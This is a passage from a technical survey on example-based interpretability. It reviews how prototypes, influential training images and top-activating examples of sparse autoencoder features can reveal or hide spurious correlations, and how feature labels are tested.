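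Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the signal. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did.

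One explanation they tested ranks training images by *influence*, an estimate of how much the loss on a given test image would change if a training image had more weight. This isn't a typicality ranking, but it also relies on showing people training examples. When the test image had the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images had it too. When the test image lacked the signal, the rankings from faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. The method could therefore confirm a suspected signal, but only for someone who already knew to choose a test image containing it.

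One common measure of quality counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. This measure could make the fault look like a strength, because all the tagged images are in one class and a network that relies on the tag can get a high count.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers. SmoothGrad marks the pixels that affect the network's answer, and TCAV measures how sensitive the network is to a concept the user specified in advance.

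| Shown to participants | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw training images were more cautious than people who saw only predictions, but their median rating was 3 on a five-point scale for both faulty and sound networks. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty network. Medians can miss small differences, so the training images may have helped slightly, but there is no sign that they exposed the fault.

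*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argues that some types may be effective even when the signal is unknown. However, a person may still overlook a difference that a measure can detect.

Audits based on prototypes don't require the user to choose the right test image. If many images in a class share a watermark, the class's prototypes will probably show it. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) look for typical ways of reaching a prediction instead of typical images. For each training image of a class, they calculate how much every unit in one layer of the network contributed to the prediction. They then group these lists of contributions, treat the centre of each group as a prototype, and display the training image nearest to it.

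For ImageNet's "carton" class, the most characteristic feature of the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark across the whole picture. Blur contributed to predictions of "Windsor tie" and "milk can", apparently because many training images in these classes have low resolution. Other prototypes revealed wrong labels: tigers in "tiger cat", buses in "passenger car", and leopard lacewing butterflies in "lacewing", a class for a different insect.

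Dreyer and colleagues also looked at groups of images far from any prototype. One group showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network was using the cats as evidence for "carton". When they increased the number of prototypes, this group had its own prototype. The number of prototypes, which the user chooses, can therefore affect whether such a fault appears among the typical examples or the outliers.

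These discoveries don't contradict the experiments with planted signals. Dreyer and colleagues are specialists who examined individual units and heatmaps as well as images, whereas many of the 200 participants had never trained a model. An audit also doesn't reveal how many faults it missed. To confirm a discovery, an auditor could use Adebayo and colleagues' check, pasting the watermark onto other photographs and counting how many the model reclassifies as "carton".

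Dreyer and colleagues also measured how well distance from the prototypes identifies images that don't belong. For networks trained on bird species, the average AUC for spotting images from unrelated collections was 0.98. For telling apart similar ImageNet animals, such as different cats, it was between 0.71 and 0.83, depending on the network. In H-CAT, too, foreign images were easier to detect than realistic label errors.

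Outliers can also expose a shortcut. Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes and found that it quickly forgot airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. This suggested that the network had learned to associate airplanes with blue backgrounds and horses with green ones, much as Stock and Cisse's prototypes and criticisms had suggested a link between skin colour and basketball.

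### Removing a faulty prototype

When a user finds a bad prototype in a ProtoPNet, correcting the network normally means retraining it with new constraints, which can take days and may not work. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish et al., 2025) instead lets users choose from a large set of ready-made alternative networks. Its method, Proto-RSet, keeps the embedding and the prototypes fixed and varies only the final weights, which determine how much each prototype counts.

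If $w^*$ is the best list of weights and $\ell(w^*)$ is its loss on the training data, the acceptable alternatives are approximately those for which

$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\ \le\ \theta-\ell(w^*),$$

where $\theta$ is the highest loss the user will accept and $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. To remove a prototype, Proto-RSet looks for acceptable weights in which that prototype's weight is zero. If there are none, it tells the user that the prototype can't go.

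Suppose two prototypes each have weight 1, $H$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and the loss may rise by at most 0.3. Setting the second weight to zero and changing nothing else raises the loss by 0.5, which exceeds the limit. If the first weight also rises to 1.8, the loss increases by 0.18, so the second prototype can be removed. In one of the bird classifiers, removing a prototype similarly led Proto-RSet to roughly double the weight of another.

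Donnelly and colleagues computed Proto-RSet in less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of network and dataset. Test accuracy held up as they removed up to 100 random prototypes, but it also did so when they simply deleted the prototypes and re-optimised the remaining weights. In their user study, people used Proto-RSet to remove a bias that the researchers had planted in a bird classifier. This tests correction as well as detection, but an artificial bias may be easier to recognise than a real one.

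Proto-RSet's guarantee covers only the loss on the training data, where a spurious signal can be useful. If nearly every carton has a watermark, removing the watermark prototype might raise the loss above the limit, and Proto-RSet would report that the prototype is needed. Another prototype may respond to the watermark too, because the embedding hasn't changed. A user who removes a prototype still has to test the edited network on images without the signal.

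## Examples that strongly activate an internal unit

Prototypes show what a class or dataset contains. Researchers also use examples to find out what a single part of a network does. They collect its *top-activating examples*, the ones it responds to most strongly, and look for what these examples have in common. This is a very common first step in studying the inside of a language model.

### From a unit to a label

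The simplest unit to study is a *neuron*, a single number in the network's internal calculation. Its value for a given input is its *activation*. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express a layer's activations as a much larger set of *features*, of which only a few are active at once. If $x$ is the list of activations in the layer, feature $i$ has the activation

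$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\ w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

and the autoencoder reconstructs the layer as $\hat x=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Training sets $w_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$ so that $\hat x$ is close to $x$, with a penalty on activations that keeps most features at zero.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. In random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons were much harder to interpret than the features and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

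Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. Rank the passages by activation.
3. Take the top few and mark the words that activated the feature.
4. Ask a language model what the passages have in common. Its answer is the label.
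5. Test the label on other text.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of this procedure, which used the top five, ten or twenty examples. Researchers mainly test the resulting labels in two ways. In a *prediction* test, a model reads the label and predicts which new passages activate the feature. Labels that are too narrow tend to fail this test because they miss some of the passages that do. In a *generation* test, a model writes new text from the label, and researchers check whether the feature responds to it. This test tends to catch labels that are too broad, since much of the text that fits them doesn't activate the feature.

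### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The top examples are extremes, so they may not be typical of the unit's activity. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages in a collection:

| Activation | Passages | About chess | About another contest between two sides | About something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 8 | 380 | 60 | 290 | 30 |
| Below 3 | 600 | 20 | 310 | 270 |

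The ten strongest passages are all about chess, so they suggest the label "chess". Ten random passages from the middle range would include one or two about chess and seven or eight about lawsuits, elections or football matches, which suggests the label "contests between two sides". That label fits 700 of the 1,000 passages, compared with 100 for "chess".

The usual tests could easily miss that the label "chess" is too narrow. New text about chess would activate the feature strongly, so the label would pass a generation test. It would also pass a prediction test that compared the next ten strongest passages with random text. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of prediction test for image features. A language model writes a label from five of the ten images that most strongly activate a feature, then uses the label to predict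 activations on the other five and on five random images. To show that "chess" is too narrow, a prediction test would have to include passages from the middle of the feature's activation range.

Real features show the same pattern. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest examples were about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones seemed to concern international conflict in general. Another feature's strongest examples were about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker examples included the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise*, which shares its name with a shuttle, and the word "shuttle" in a context unrelated to space.

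Templeton and colleagues measured how closely examples matched a feature's label at different levels of activation, using four features with fairly simple meanings. They had a language model score about 1,000 activating examples of each feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. The most strongly activating examples matched well, and the match became looser as activation fell. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other bridges and monuments.

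One possible explanation is that a feature responds most strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ones. Its activation would then be a typicality score, and its top examples would be prototypes. But Templeton and colleagues also suggest that a weak activation could reflect uncertainty about whether the concept is present, that the autoencoder may separate similar features imperfectly, or that the label may be slightly wrong.

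It also makes sense to concentrate on the strongest examples because strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This supports the feature's label but doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary levels.

A simple remedy is to show examples from several levels of activation. Choosing uniformly at random from all the active passages would yield mostly weak ones, which may be noise. Another option is to make each passage's chance of selection proportional to its activation. If the average activations in the three rows of the table are 9, 5 and 1, about 71% of the selected passages would come from the middle row and 7% from the top.

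### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The examples that most strongly activate a unit depend on the text collection they are drawn from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT's final layer using four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. Among the Quora questions, the strongest examples for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meaning would have differed between collections.

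Other neurons behaved similarly. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. The sets came from 25 neurons, 33 random directions (random weighted sums of the neurons) and 29 random draws of sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws. Across the four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

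The result for random directions is the most worrying, because there is no reason to expect a random mixture of neurons to represent a single concept. A clear pattern among a unit's top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a meaning of its own.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the embeddings. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. A few remote sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples. The most distant 1% of the Quora questions supplied 48% of that collection's top examples, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed them. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns in random sentences.

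They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their figures are also a reason to compare units with random directions, since a method that finds equally clear meanings in both doesn't show that the units are special. The percentages come from sentence embeddings in one small model, so they may not apply to sparse autoencoder features.

### Tests with people

Much of the evidence on whether people learn anything from top examples comes from an experiment that Borowski and colleagues designed for image networks in 2021. Participants saw the images that activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues later ran the experiment on nine vision models and concluded that more capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants chose correctly 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32,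 a vision transformer, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked whether people could succeed at this task without understanding the unit. They kept the weakest images but replaced the strongest with images from the exact middle of the ranking, which revealed almost nothing about what activated the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could rule out a candidate that resembled the weakest images. For example, if those all showed corn, a new picture of corn was probably the wrong answer.

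Elimination therefore explains some of the earlier success, but not most of it. For ResNet-50 it accounts for roughly 10 of the 33 points above chance, and for ViT-B/32 about 4 of 30. Subtracting the control scores reverses the models' order, putting ViT-B/32 ahead of ResNet-50 by 26 points to 23. That lead is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the control scores, so the two models may be equally interpretable.

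Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. In each trial, participants saw the nine images that most activated a feature, heatmaps of where the feature was active, and an artificial image that activated it strongly. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers.

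On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicking score was 86 for the larger of two models trained on labelled images. It was about 80 for the smaller one and for the general-purpose models CLIP and DINOv3, and about 71 for SigLIP and DINOv2. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though it had the lowest clicking score. All participants saw top images, so the study doesn't show whether images from several activation levels would have worked better.

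Researchers can also test people on the labels alone. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The experts wrote three phrases that should activate each feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. Some labels were ordinary descriptions, and others used a compact notation that listed exact words, word forms or categories. The notation worked at least as well as the descriptions for nine of the 12 features.

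One feature responded to forms of the phrase "expected to". Its ordinary label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation, so one participant assumed that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature, but the sentence activated it strongly. The notation could also be too brief. Given only "days of the week" as a category, many people wrote "Monday", which had little effect because the feature responded best to days within full sentences. Boggust and colleagues chose features that already had accurate labels, so people would probably do worse with randomly chosen features.

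### Rewordings and other languages

A list of a feature's top examples doesn't show which similar texts fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, without using a label for the feature. They took ten of those examples from the top of the ranking and sampled five more with weights based on activation. Of 1,347 features that scored well on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

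Badly written texts don't explain the failures. People who didn't know the source of each text judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. The true failure rate could be higher than 82 in 1,347, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones.

Rare features seem to be less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features score 6.0, 1.3 and 1.2. If a rewording with the same meaning lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. In tests on GPT-2, a rare feature had a 65% chance of staying active after a rewording when $k$ was 32, but only a 50% chance when $k$ was 128,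 even though the autoencoder reconstructed the network's activations more accurately at the higher $k$.

Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, while those furthest above it dropped out 0.6% of the time. Top-activating examples usually lie far above the cutoff, so they show a feature where it is least likely to drop out.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features across languages, using 300 sentences and a 27-billion-parameter language model. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing the words. Karne selected features that had labels describing a topic and were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same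 sentence.

| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, standard translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. The selection favours English and Russian, which explains part of the gap between them and Serbian. The gap between the two Serbian alphabets is better evidence, because the selection used neither Serbian version. Karne suggests that the model had probably trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script.

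The test covered only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that counted as inactive might have been active earlier in the sentence. A related feature may also have taken its place. Even so, someone who used a feature labelled "violent content" to monitor a model could miss such content in some languages, and they could not tell this from the label.

### Text written from a label

Generation tests suggest that many labels are wrong or too vague. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue of features, for two layers in each of three language models. Text written from the default labels activated the intended feature only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on the layer. Labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised this to between 19% and 56%.

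One default label described coding syntax and web development, but text written from that label didn't activate the feature, which responded to the programming language Dart. GPT-5 labelled another feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". Ordinary sentences with such verbs didn't activate it, but text with invented film titles containing the word "Hates" did. The label sounds plausible before it is tested because many verbs ending in "-s" could fit a list of top examples.

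### Describing a unit without retrieved examples

Some newer methods give a language model the internal activations themselves instead of passages from a collection. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained a model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This test concerns what a model represents at one moment, rather than what a feature responds to across many texts.

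On features, the oracles did slightly worse than the default Neuronpedia labels in all six layers that He and colleagues tested. Between 10% and 31% of the texts written from the oracles' labels activated the feature. The method He and colleagues developed did best, at 27% to 58%. It trains a model to describe a feature from its list of numbers and rewards descriptions that lead to strongly activating text. It also led on five of the six layers in a test of whether labels matched activating inputs, though sometimes by less than one point.

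The method partly depends on top examples, because it first learns from Neuronpedia's labels. Its reward also depends on the strongest activation that a description produces. For the feature in the chess example, this reward would favour "chess" over "contests between two sides".

A model can also write the examples. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible. With eight attempts per feature, it activated 89% of 512 features. For about 30% of them, its text activated the feature more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens.

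These stronger examples led to worse labels. Labels based on the generated text matched 38% of the passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for labels based on passages from the collection. The labels from generated text were better at excluding passages that didn't activate the feature, so they were accurate but too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues think this happened because the generated texts were too alike, although choosing a more varied set didn't close the gap. This is the clearest evidence that finding ever stronger examples doesn't lead to a complete description.

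Written examples were more useful for identifying single concepts. A language model was given eight texts for a direction that researchers had built from a known concept. It picked the right concept from ten options 96% of the time with written examples and 61% of the time with passages from the collection. A *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words that another model can use to reconstruct them, reached 93%. Researchers disagree about whether such descriptions reveal what the network represents or partly reflect information already in the describing model. A written example is easier to check because running it through the network once shows whether it activates the unit, though not what else activates it.
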